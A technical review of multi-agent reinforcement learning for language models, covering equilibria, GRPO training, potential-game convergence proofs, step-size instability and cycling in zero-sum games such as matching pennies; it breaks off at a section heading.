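# Do independently fine-tuned language model agents converge to the equilibria designers intend?

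## What would it mean for separately trained language models to reach an intended equilibrium?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models mostly apply it to one model at a time. For example, a model answers a mathematics problem, a checker marks the answer, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several models whose rewards depend on one another's behaviour. One language model may write code while another tests it, or two models may bargain over a price.

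When a model trains with a bargaining partner that is also learning, its task changes as the partner changes, so an offer that earned a high reward last week may earn nothing now. Researchers call this nonstationarity. A model that trains alone on a fixed task, such as solving mathematics problems, doesn't face it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) describes the simplest response, independent learning, in which each agent ignores the fact that others are learning and treats them as part of its environment. Many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees under these conditions.

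If training language models separately settles at all, it would naturally settle at an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Designers write rewards with some joint behaviour in mind, but that behaviour may not be an equilibrium of those rewards.

### Games and equilibria

The standard model for interactions that run over many steps is the Markov game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, specify it by five things: the possible states, the actions open to each agent in each state, a reward function for each agent, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and a distribution over starting states. A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to every available action in every state. The expected return of player i, when all players follow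 the joint policy π, is the average over possible plays of

J_i(π) = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is the player's reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player i and every alternative policy π′_i,

J_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ J_i(π′_i, π_−i).

The symbol π_−i stands for the policies of everyone except i, held fixed.

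A small example from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows the condition at work. Two agents each choose one of two actions, here labelled "share" and "grab". The team earns 10 if both share, 7 if only one does and 0 if both grab. A designer who wants the 10 has to divide these earnings into individual rewards, and might do it like this (A's reward first):

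| | B shares | B grabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **A grabs** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both agents share, A can switch to grabbing and earn 6 instead of 5, so the outcome the designer wants is not an equilibrium. When A grabs and B shares, A would fall from 6 to 5 by switching and B would fall from 1 to 0. Neither gains by switching, so this outcome is an equilibrium, as is the reverse, where B grabs and A shares. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses by flipping its own fair coin, since sharing and grabbing both earn 3 on average against a partner that does the same. The team totals at the three equilibria are 7, 7 and 6. Liu and colleagues also show how to divide the 7 points differently so that the agents reach the intended outcome. If a lone grabber gets 4 and its partner 3, each agent earns more by sharing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium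 is for both to share, for a team total of 10.

A coarse correlated equilibrium relaxes the Nash condition by letting the players' choices depend on one another. It is a distribution over joint play in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action. Suppose a referee flips a coin to decide which of the two agents grabs and which shares. Each agent then averages 3.5. An agent that always shared, or always grabbed, while the other followed the referee would average 3, so both do better by following the referee.

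How hard an equilibrium is to reach depends heavily on how the players' rewards are related. In a potential game, when one player alone changes its policy, a shared function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. The simplest example is a team whose members all receive the same reward. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) extends the definition to many-step games by letting the potential depend on the state. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player's Nash equilibrium policy does as well against its worst opponent as any policy can. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards. They include social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues use, in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns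 5 while its partner earns 0. If that game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### How a language model becomes a player

To fit a language model into this scheme, researchers represent both the situation and the move as text. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) writes observations and actions as sequences of tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce. The next observation is often the old text with the new text appended. The conversation so far serves as the state, though strictly it is an observation, since a model may not see its partner's instructions. One could count each token as an action, which gives relatively few possible actions at each step but a very long game. Liu and colleagues instead count a whole response as one action, so the game lasts only a few turns but the number of possible actions is astronomically large. They regard the best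 choice as an open question.

The learning rule is usually a policy gradient. The trainer samples responses, scores them, and computes the weight change that would make each one more probable. It then scales that change by how far the response's score is above or below a baseline, typically an average. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

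Most of the recent language model work uses one version of this rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the baseline. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the baseline from the group itself:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

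Suppose a model writes four answers, and the first earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. Each answer's contribution to the weight update is multiplied by its advantage.

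If the checker is a second model that is also learning, the same four answers might earn 0, 1, 1, 1 after a few hundred updates. The first answer's advantage would then be −1.73, and training would start to make that answer less likely instead of more likely.

Long conversations make it harder to group samples for comparison, because after the first turn no two games share a prompt. Piche and colleagues therefore play several complete games from the same random seed, so that differences in return come from the agents' choices rather than the game's random setup. Liu and colleagues average the team's joint return over a group of samples and give every agent the same advantage.

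Training can also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gauges how differently two models distribute probability over text. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing odd language that happens to score well, but it also changes the game. Each model now maximises its reward minus the penalty, so the point where training settles need not be an equilibrium of the rewards alone. A strong enough penalty would keep two models that start out sharing close to "share, share" in the table above, even though the rewards favour grabbing. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. Multi-agent reports tend to use much less. Liu and colleagues set it to zero in their stated objective, and Piche and colleagues used zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in their two bargaining games. In those runs, the models play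 very nearly the game in the reward table.

The other component is the adapter, usually a type called LoRA, which is a small set of new weights added to the base model. The trainer freezes the base model and trains only the adapter. Several policies can then share one copy of the base model, each with its own adapter. This makes it practical to train several agents at once, or to keep dozens of an agent's past versions to train against, as Piche and colleagues do.

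### Degrees of independence

The phrase "multi-agent training" covers arrangements that differ in whether the agents share weights and whether they share a reward. A game theorist would treat these arrangements differently.

In the most independent setup, each learner is a separate model that updates its own weights from its own reward. Most of the theory describes this setup. Few language model reports use it, partly because of the cost, though the tools exist. *AgentJet* (2026) describes a training framework that can run the same game of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, with either one shared policy or several independently optimised policies.

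Training separate adapters on one frozen base model comes close to training separate models and takes less compute. The agents learn separately but start as the same model, with the same tendencies. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small teams this way, such as an answerer with an evaluator or three voters with an aggregator. They gave every role the same reward, based on whether the team's final answer was correct.

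Liu and colleagues train models with fully separate weights on a shared reward. In their coding task, one 3-billion-parameter model writes a helper function and another writes the main function without communicating, and both learn from a single joint score. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which also uses one collective reward, observes that few methods train every agent on such a reward unaltered. Others train only the planner and freeze the workers, or estimate how much each agent contributed and adjust its reward to match.

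In the least separate setup, one set of weights plays every role. Many reports labeled "multi-agent" use this setup, including SPIRAL, a 2025 system for zero-sum language games, and the main experiments of *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), where one model both searches for information and writes the answer. Piche and colleagues also use one set of weights in their main runs, even though the two sides in their games have conflicting rewards.

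Sharing weights between agents saves resources, but it also limits which equilibria they can reach. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, but when players share one set of weights, changing the weights for one changes them for all. In the sharing game, a single policy with no information about which seat it occupies must play the same way in both. It therefore cannot reach the two equilibria worth 7, in which one agent grabs and the other shares, and can reach only the coin-flipping equilibrium worth 6. Real systems give the model its role in the prompt, which loosens this constraint but does not remove it.

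Sharing a policy also couples the roles in a way that a payoff table doesn't capture. Zeng and colleagues found that under a shared policy the role with the shortest outputs, usually the one that decides on the final answer, accounted for far more than an even share of the weight updates, and the roles that did the solving learned slowly. When the updates were reweighted, the shared policy learned as fast as separate adapters and reached the same peak accuracy. So at least part of the difference between "shared" and "independent" in their experiments came from how the updates were divided among roles, and had little to do with strategy. Specialisation may also contribute. In the search-and-answer experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters then overtook it and kept widening their lead as the two roles specialised.

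### Whose intention?

"Intended" has a clear meaning when one designer trains the whole team. Liu and colleagues say that none of their agents is self-interested. Any individual rewards are tools that the designer can rewrite when the team ends up at 7 instead of 10. The meaning is also clear when a developer trains an attacker against a defender, because the developer chose both of their conflicting rewards to make the defender robust.

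The situation is different when several parties each train their own agent. Piche and colleagues give the example of language model crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline. Each operator presumably wanted the data, and none intended the outage. There was no intended equilibrium for the crawlers to reach. An observer can still judge the outcome by a standard such as the highest total return, and researchers usually do, but nobody involved has the authority to set the rewards to match that standard.

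Zero-shot coordination falls between these two cases. Independent parties agree only on a learning algorithm, train their agents separately, and need the agents to work together the first time they meet. The parties share an intention, but no single party controls all of the training.

### Three ways to miss

Training can fail to settle on an equilibrium. If one player in rock-paper-scissors leans towards rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the other responds with rock. Each update improves a player's results against the current opponent, but the players keep cycling. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria in games with continuous actions usually cycled or diverged.

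Training can instead settle on an equilibrium the designer did not want. Two agents that end up at "grab, share" have learned correctly, and further training will not change what they do. The problem is in the rewards, or in whatever led the pair to this equilibrium when a better one was available.

Training can also lead models to an equilibrium of a different game from the one the designer had in mind. Liu and colleagues trained two models to summarise the same Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The reward was based on the ratio of the two lengths, the overlap in vocabulary, and the number of kinds of transition word ("however", "for example"). The trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel. The reward did not measure accuracy, so two models could reach the best equilibrium of this game while misreporting every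 post. Liu and colleagues present the metrics as simple stand-ins for a richer reward, and they do not report that the summaries were inaccurate.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. A run that cycles may need a smaller step size or a different update rule. A run stuck at a bad equilibrium needs different rewards or a different starting point, and a gentler update rule will only make it more stable there. If the reward is misspecified, optimising it better makes the outcome worse.

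### Why a flat reward curve proves nothing

Training reports usually show average reward against training steps. For several reasons, a curve that has levelled off is not enough to show that the agents have reached equilibrium.

When one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, the two sides' rewards cancel, so its average reward stays at zero throughout training whether it is improving, standing still or cycling between strategies.

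With GRPO, a curve can also go flat because there is no learning signal. If all four answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this happens no matter how many of the answers are wrong.

Most fundamentally, a flat reward curve does not establish an equilibrium because it records only what the agents did, whereas equilibrium requires that neither agent could earn more by switching to a different policy. Two models that share nearly every time in the sharing game will earn a steady 5 each, and if neither ever samples the response "grab", neither will discover that it would earn 6. Their reward curve is flat at the intended outcome, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, and a slightly different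 prompt or a new partner could end the sharing.

### Testing for an equilibrium

The direct test is to go looking for the profitable deviation. One freezes every policy but one and trains a fresh learner in the empty seat. Nothing else is moving now, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. If it earns clearly more than the policy it replaced, the original agents were not at an equilibrium. Doing this for each seat and adding up the gains gives a quantity called NashConv:

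NashConv(π) = Σ_i [ max over π′_i of J_i(π′_i, π_−i) − J_i(π) ].

NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the sharing game, "share, share" has a NashConv of 2, since each agent could gain 1 by changing only its own action, and "grab, share" has a NashConv of 0. NashConv can therefore show that agents have reached an equilibrium, but not whether it is the one the designer intended. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers use the term exploitability for either NashConv or half of it, depending on the author.

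Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested how closely a learned opponent could estimate an agent's exploitability in games small enough to compute the exact answer. They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent on Leduc poker, a six-card version of the game. The agent's exact NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than random play, and the learned exploiters recovered 4.46 of that. A strong conventional poker program beat the same agent by only 0.72 per game, so head-to-head results made the agent look much stronger than it was.

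A learner that finds a gain shows that the policies are not in equilibrium, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are, because the learner may have searched badly. In a larger poker game, against a policy that calls every bet, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won only 69% of the maximum possible. A language model's space of possible responses is even larger, so how strongly a failed attack suggests an equilibrium depends on how much effort went into it. Piche and colleagues apply the method to language models by training a new learner against a frozen opponent.

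A second test pairs agents from different training runs. Lanctot and colleagues repeated an experiment several times, changing only the random seed, then had player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every other run. In a laser-tag game on a small map, partners that had trained together scored 30.44 on average and partners from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. The loss was 72% on the map where the agents could see the least of their surroundings, and 0.3% in an apple-gathering game that needed no coordination.

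 <!-- The bracketed "PLACEHOLDER" just before this comment is a slip of mine and should be deleted. -->

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calls this kind of pairing cross-play. It can detect incompatible conventions, which the search for deviations cannot. Suppose one run of the sharing game ends with A grabbing and B sharing, and another ends with A sharing and B grabbing. Both pairs are at an equilibrium, and each pair earns 7. If they exchange partners, both agents share in one new pair, which earns 10, and both grab in the other, which earns 0. The average drops from 7 to 5 because each run settled on its own convention, which an agent from another run has no way of knowing.

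Agents from two companies would differ by more than their random seeds, because the companies would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether the extra difference matters by training 22 variants of one coordination algorithm with eight seeds each. Among the 11 variants that learned to play competently, partners from the same variant but different seeds averaged 4.89 points, and partners from different variants averaged 4.85. Pairing across seeds was therefore a fair substitute for pairing across variants, at least for that algorithm in one game.

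Language models may cooperate better with unfamiliar partners than small networks trained from scratch do, because they all learned from much the same human text. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two commercial models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's hand but their own. Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini scored 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, whereas the scores of conventional reinforcement learning agents usually collapse in mixed teams. But nobody had trained those models together, so they could not have developed private conventions. Piche and colleagues did train their agents together, using eight seeds, but tested them only with partners from the same seed, so their results don't show how the agents would perform with partners from another run.

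## Do independent learners converge when their interests are aligned?

Independent learners provably converge in potential games if their steps are small enough. This guarantee doesn't cover every game in which the players' interests look aligned, though it does cover some in which they look opposed. Language model training also breaks several of the guarantee's assumptions.

### What counts as aligned

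In a game with a single round, a function Φ of the joint action is a potential if, for every player i and any two of its actions a_i and a′_i,

r_i(a_i, a_−i) − r_i(a′_i, a_−i) = Φ(a_i, a_−i) − Φ(a′_i, a_−i).

When the whole team shares a reward r, the potential function Φ is r. More generally, each player's reward can equal Φ plus any amount that depends only on the other players' actions.

That freedom lets a designer give individual credit without losing the potential. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to do this by paying each agent its marginal contribution. In the sharing game from the previous section, where the team earns 10, 7 or 0, each agent would receive the team's earnings minus what the team would have earned had that agent grabbed. An agent that shares then receives 3 if its partner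 shares and 7 if its partner grabs, while an agent that grabs always receives 0. Both agents therefore share, and the team earns 10.

Interests are "aligned" here only in the sense that one function, the potential, tracks every player's incentive to switch, and that function need not be the quantity the designer cares about. The game with the original division of the earnings, under which a lone grabber took 6 and its partner 1, is also a potential game. Its potential is 0 when both share, 1 when exactly one grabs and 0 when both grab, so learners that increase it move away from mutual sharing, the outcome worth 10. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game too, and its potential is highest when both players defect.

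A common reward doesn't turn a team into a single learner either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner choosing everyone's actions faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Independent learners don't, because several joint actions may be equally good and no learner knows which one the others will pick.

For games with many steps, *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, by Leonardos, Overman, Panageas and Piliouras, applies the same condition to whole policies and long-run returns. Write V_i(s; π) for player i's expected return from state s under the joint policy π. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every player, every state and every change of that player's policy,

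V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) − V_i(s; π′_i, π_−i) = Φ(s; π_i, π_−i) − Φ(s; π′_i, π_−i).

Leonardos and colleagues show with two small examples that checking each state separately can't establish whether a game is a Markov potential game. Every state can be a potential game without the whole game being a Markov potential game, and the reverse can also happen.

In one example, a game has two states. The first always pays player A 2 and player B nothing, and the second does the reverse. The players' choices don't affect the rewards within a state, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the game stays in the same state if the players choose the same number and switches if they choose different ones. In the first state, A therefore wants to match B and B wants to mismatch A, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which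 no player randomises. This game has none, so it isn't a Markov potential game.

The other example contains a state where one player's gain is the other's loss. The next state gives each player the reward its opponent just received, scaled up to offset discounting, so both players receive the same discounted total over the two steps. The game as a whole is a Markov potential game, provided the players' actions don't affect how often it returns to the competitive state.

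The state-by-state check is valid if the players' actions do not affect which state comes next, or if the part of each player's reward that falls outside the potential meets a strict regularity condition across states. The first condition fails in a conversation because every message becomes part of the next state. Identical rewards automatically meet the second, so a shared reward is the simplest safe choice for a team of language models.

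### Why small simultaneous steps reach an equilibrium

Suppose every player runs projected gradient ascent on its own return. At each step, a player shifts its action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its return fastest, then adjusts them so they are valid probabilities again. All players update at the same time, and none sees the others' rewards.

In a Markov potential game, V_i equals Φ plus a term that player i's policy cannot affect. Differentiating with respect to that policy removes the extra term:

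∇_{π_i} V_i = ∇_{π_i} Φ.

Each player's gradient is therefore one block of the gradient of Φ, and together the blocks form the full gradient. The players are jointly running gradient ascent on Φ, although none of them needs to compute Φ.

Gradient ascent raises a function at every step if the steps are small enough given how quickly the gradient changes. Leonardos and colleagues bound that rate of change by 2nγA/(1 − γ)³, where n is the number of players, A the largest number of actions available to any player and γ the discount factor. They set the step size to the inverse of this bound. Each update then raises Φ by an amount proportional to the square of the distance the policies moved. Since Φ has a maximum, the policies must at some point almost stop moving, and no small change in any player's policy then raises Φ noticeably.

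This isn't yet an equilibrium, because a player might still gain from a large change. Gradient dominance, a property of single-agent problems, closes the gap. It applies to player i whenever the other players' policies stay fixed:

(gain from the best possible policy) ≤ D/(1 − γ) × (best first-order gain from moving towards any other policy).

The coverage coefficient D is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, of how often play visits a state to how often play starts there. If a player gains nothing from small changes to its policy, the right-hand side is zero, so the player gains nothing from large changes either. When this holds for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

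The argument covers only one player's deviation at a time, so it doesn't rule out a poor outcome that the players could improve only by switching together. Suppose a team earns 10 if both agents follow plan A, 6 if both follow plan B and 0 if they differ. When both follow B, neither gains by switching alone, so learning stops there. The theorem guarantees that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. Which one they reach depends partly on where they start, as a later section discusses.

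### How long it takes

With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that at least one of the first

T = 16·n·γ·D²·S·A·Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵·ε²)

joint policies is within ε of equilibrium, where S is the number of states and Φ_max bounds the potential. "Within ε" means that no player could gain more than ε by switching. Halving ε takes four times as many updates. If players estimate their gradients from sampled play, the count grows as 1/ε⁶, and halving ε takes 64 times as many. The theorem doesn't identify which of the T policies is the good one.

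These are worst-case figures. The paper's own experiment had eight agents, four locations to choose from, two states and γ = 0.99. For ε = 0.1, and with D and Φ_max generously set to 1, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ updates, and the guaranteed step size is about 10⁻⁸. The experiment used a step size of 10⁻⁴, thousands of times larger, and all ten runs still reached the expected equilibrium. At 10⁻³, training no longer converged consistently.

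Later work improved the update rule. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies its signal by how often the policy visits a state and how often it takes an action, so learning crawls wherever either is rare. The natural policy gradient cancels these factors. In terms of probabilities, the update is

new π_i(a|s) ∝ old π_i(a|s) × exp(η·A_i(s, a)/(1 − γ)),

where η is the step size and the advantage A_i(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average. Game theorists already knew this rule as multiplicative weights. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, proved last-iterate convergence for it with a constant step size: the policies themselves settle, so the final ones are the ones to keep. Their proof gives no rate, and it caps the step size at a value that shrinks with the square of the number of players.

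For games with very many states, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, cancelled only the state-frequency factor. Their bound still grows as 1/ε² but no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. It also improves when all players share the same reward, because poor coverage then enters to the first power instead of up to the fourth. They extended the method to sampled play in games too large for a table. This version needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples and assumes that each player's action values are a linear function of known features.

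Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, brought the count down to order 1/ε, which matches the single-agent rate. Their bound on the average distance from equilibrium over K updates is

(2Mφ / (K(1 − γ))) × (1 + 2√n·φ / (c·δ·(1 − γ))),

where φ bounds the potential's value at a single step and M is another coverage coefficient. The quantity c is the smallest probability that any player ever puts on its currently best actions. The suboptimality gap δ is the smallest difference in advantage between a best action and the runner-up. If either is close to zero, the bound becomes very loose. A tiny c describes players stuck on a plateau, far from equilibrium but with almost no gradient to follow. In a random team game with three agents, Sun and colleagues saw c climb towards 1 and δ settle at a positive value,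 but they note that one can construct games in which the gap is zero.

All the 1/ε and 1/ε² results assume that each player knows its exact gradient. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) removes that assumption. Each player sees only the cost it incurs at each step, play never restarts, and the game needs only an approximate potential. The bound has no coverage coefficient. But the average distance from equilibrium shrinks more slowly, roughly as T^(−2/15) over T steps, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. It also shrinks only down to a floor, which rises with the error in the potential and with how strongly one player's action can change the next state.

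### When the steps are too large

Two agents each pick one of two tasks. The team earns 1 if they pick different tasks and 0 otherwise. The agents pick the first task with probabilities x and y, so the potential, which is the expected team reward, is x + y − 2xy. Both probabilities start at 0.70, and the agents update them by multiplicative weights, using exact expected rewards.

| Update | Step size 0.5: probability of first task | Team reward | Step size 5: probability of first task | Team reward |
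| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.50 | alternates between 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.25 |

Both agents are right that the first task is overcrowded. With the large step, both abandon it at once and crowd the second task instead. If the probabilities change by Δx and Δy, the team reward changes by

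(1 − 2y)·Δx + (1 − 2x)·Δy − 2·Δx·Δy.

The first two terms are what each agent would gain by moving alone, and the last is the interaction between their moves. In the first small update, the separate gains add up to 0.035 and the interaction subtracts 0.004. In the first large update, the gains add up to 0.368 and the interaction subtracts 0.423. The gains shrink in proportion to the step size and the interaction in proportion to its square, which is why small steps raise the potential. For single-round games with rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues prove that the potential rises at every update if the step size is below 1/√n, or about 0.71 for two players.

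Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) analysed the case on the right-hand side of the table, up to a change of units, in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*. In a congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads, and delays on each road grow as more players use it. With two players and two identical roads, they proved that almost every shared starting probability leads to a cycle between two points. When they made delays on one road 40% longer and increased the step size further, the players' behaviour could become chaotic, with cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle.

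These proofs assume that both players start with exactly the same policy, and the outcome of the two-task game depends heavily on that assumption. If one agent starts at 0.70 and the other at 0.69, the large step still makes them swing back and forth at first, but the difference between them grows with each update. After six updates, each has its own task and the team earns nearly 1. With small steps, they reach the same outcome more slowly. The identical agents on the left of the table do worse because they settle on the coin-flipping equilibrium, which is worth 0.5. Sampling noise would normally separate two independent learners, but it can't separate agents that share a policy if that policy is the same in both seats.

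In large populations, by contrast, behaviour that starts near the cycle moves towards it. Piliouras and colleagues study N players choosing between two identical roads, where travel time grows as the p-th power of the traffic. Above a critical step size, the population swings between the roads forever, and as the step size grows, the average travel time approaches 2^p times the optimum. The critical step size shrinks as 1/N^p, so a step size that works for a few players fails for many. They also find chaos under projected gradient descent, the rule in the convergence theorem. A safe step size exists, but choosing it requires knowing the number of players and how travel time depends on traffic, which an independent learner doesn't know.

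The outcome does not always depend on step size alone. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) presents a game in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so the starting point determines whether the learners converge or behave chaotically.

*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reports instability even when players adjust their step sizes as they learn. The exact form of the update also matters. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that multiplying the probability of each action with cost C by 1 − εC, instead of (1 − ε)^C, lowers the potential at every step in every congestion game, as long as the learning rate ε is small enough to keep the factors positive.

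### What carries over to language models

A common reward is the easiest requirement to meet. Zeng et al. and Liu et al. both give every agent the same team score, so the score itself is a potential. Small additions to the reward can remove this property. For example, if each agent in a long conversation is also penalized for its own drift from the starting model, one agent's messages change its partner's penalty, and the game generally no longer has an exact potential.

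Trainers can only estimate gradients, because they sample a handful of responses per prompt. The sampled version of the theorem requires estimates that are correct on average and requires every player to try every action with some minimum probability. GRPO meets neither requirement. It biases the estimates by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike, and no model tries every possible response. When the whole team shares one advantage, as in Liu and colleagues' work, the reweighting is at least the same for every agent, so it doesn't make their objectives conflict.

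Coverage depends on the length of the interaction. If each model writes a single response, the only states are the prompts, and training visits them as often as it starts from them, so D is 1. In a conversation, training starts only from prompts, so every later state has a starting probability of zero, D is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. Etesami's bound does not depend on D, but its floor rises with each player's influence over the next state, and in a conversation that influence is about as large as it can be.

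Language agents often see only part of the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) addresses this problem, but only for agents whose states and observations evolve separately, which excludes agents that read each other's messages.

The proven step sizes are not a practical guide. The one for projected gradient ascent is inversely proportional to the number of available actions, which is enormous when each action is a whole response, and the eight-agent experiment showed that exceeding it doesn't necessarily cause failure. The large-population results are less of a warning for language model teams, because these are small and the developer knows how many agents there are. Whether real training runs are stable has to be measured, which a later section covers. Sun and colleagues' faster rate is doubtful here because two phrasings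 of one answer can earn almost the same reward, which pushes the suboptimality gap towards zero.

The most serious mismatch is that the theorem assumes a tabular policy, with a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. A language model has one set of weights, so an update that improves its response to one prompt changes its responses to others. Part of the proof still applies when the agents have a common reward and separate weights. Each agent's gradient is then a block of the gradient of the team's reward, so small enough exact gradient steps still increase that reward. But gradient dominance doesn't hold in general, so a model can reach a point where no small change to its weights helps, although a quite different policy would earn more. Ding and colleagues recover a guarantee for linear features and leave neural networks to future work. For a team of language models,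 the theory therefore gives a reason to expect the reward to rise under small steps, but doesn't guarantee that the agents are at an equilibrium when it stops rising.

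## Do independent learners converge when their interests are opposed?

Independent learners with opposed interests usually don't converge if each follows the gradient of its own reward. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium requires the players to randomise, their policies circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. The average of the policies over training approaches the equilibrium, but that average is hard to extract from a neural network. Several changes to the update rule make the policies themselves converge, at least in games small enough to write down as a table.

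### Matching pennies by hand

Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. If they play heads with probabilities x and y, the matcher's expected reward is (2x − 1)(2y − 1). The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.5. The two gradients are

matcher: 4(y − 0.5)
mismatcher: −4(x − 0.5).

Each player's gradient depends only on how far the other player is from 50/50. Suppose the matcher starts by playing heads with probability 0.70, the mismatcher starts with probability 0.50, and both use a step size of 0.1. The matcher's gradient is zero, so it stays at 0.70. The mismatcher's gradient is −0.8, so it moves to 0.42. The matcher now loses on average when it plays heads, so it starts to move towards tails too.

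| Update | Matcher's probability of heads | Mismatcher's probability of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

After four updates the matcher is almost at 50/50, but the mismatcher plays heads with probability 0.23, so the matcher keeps moving towards tails. Each update is at right angles to the line from the current policies to the equilibrium, so it always takes them further away, multiplying the squared distance by 1 + (4η)², where η is the step size.

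A small enough step guarantees progress in a potential game, but here it only slows the spiral. At a step size of 0.1, a full lap takes about 16 updates and would more than triple the distance from equilibrium. At 0.01, a lap takes 157 updates and adds 13%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players' policies move in a circle around the equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that the equations are those of a weight on a spring, with one player's policy as the position, the other's as the momentum, and the distance from equilibrium as the conserved energy.

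Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral must eventually reach an edge. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, let each player keep a running total of its steps and play the valid probability nearest to that total. They prove that in two-action games like this one, after finitely many rounds, at least one player is always playing a single action with certainty. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that players who learn from randomly sampled actions are also driven away from the equilibrium and towards extreme policies.

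If the players take turns, with the mismatcher responding to the matcher's new policy instead of its old one, the quantity (x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)² + 4η(x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) stays constant. The players then follow a closed loop instead of spiralling outward, but they still don't approach the equilibrium. The convergence rate of order 1/T in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) must therefore describe their average play.

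### Why the average converges

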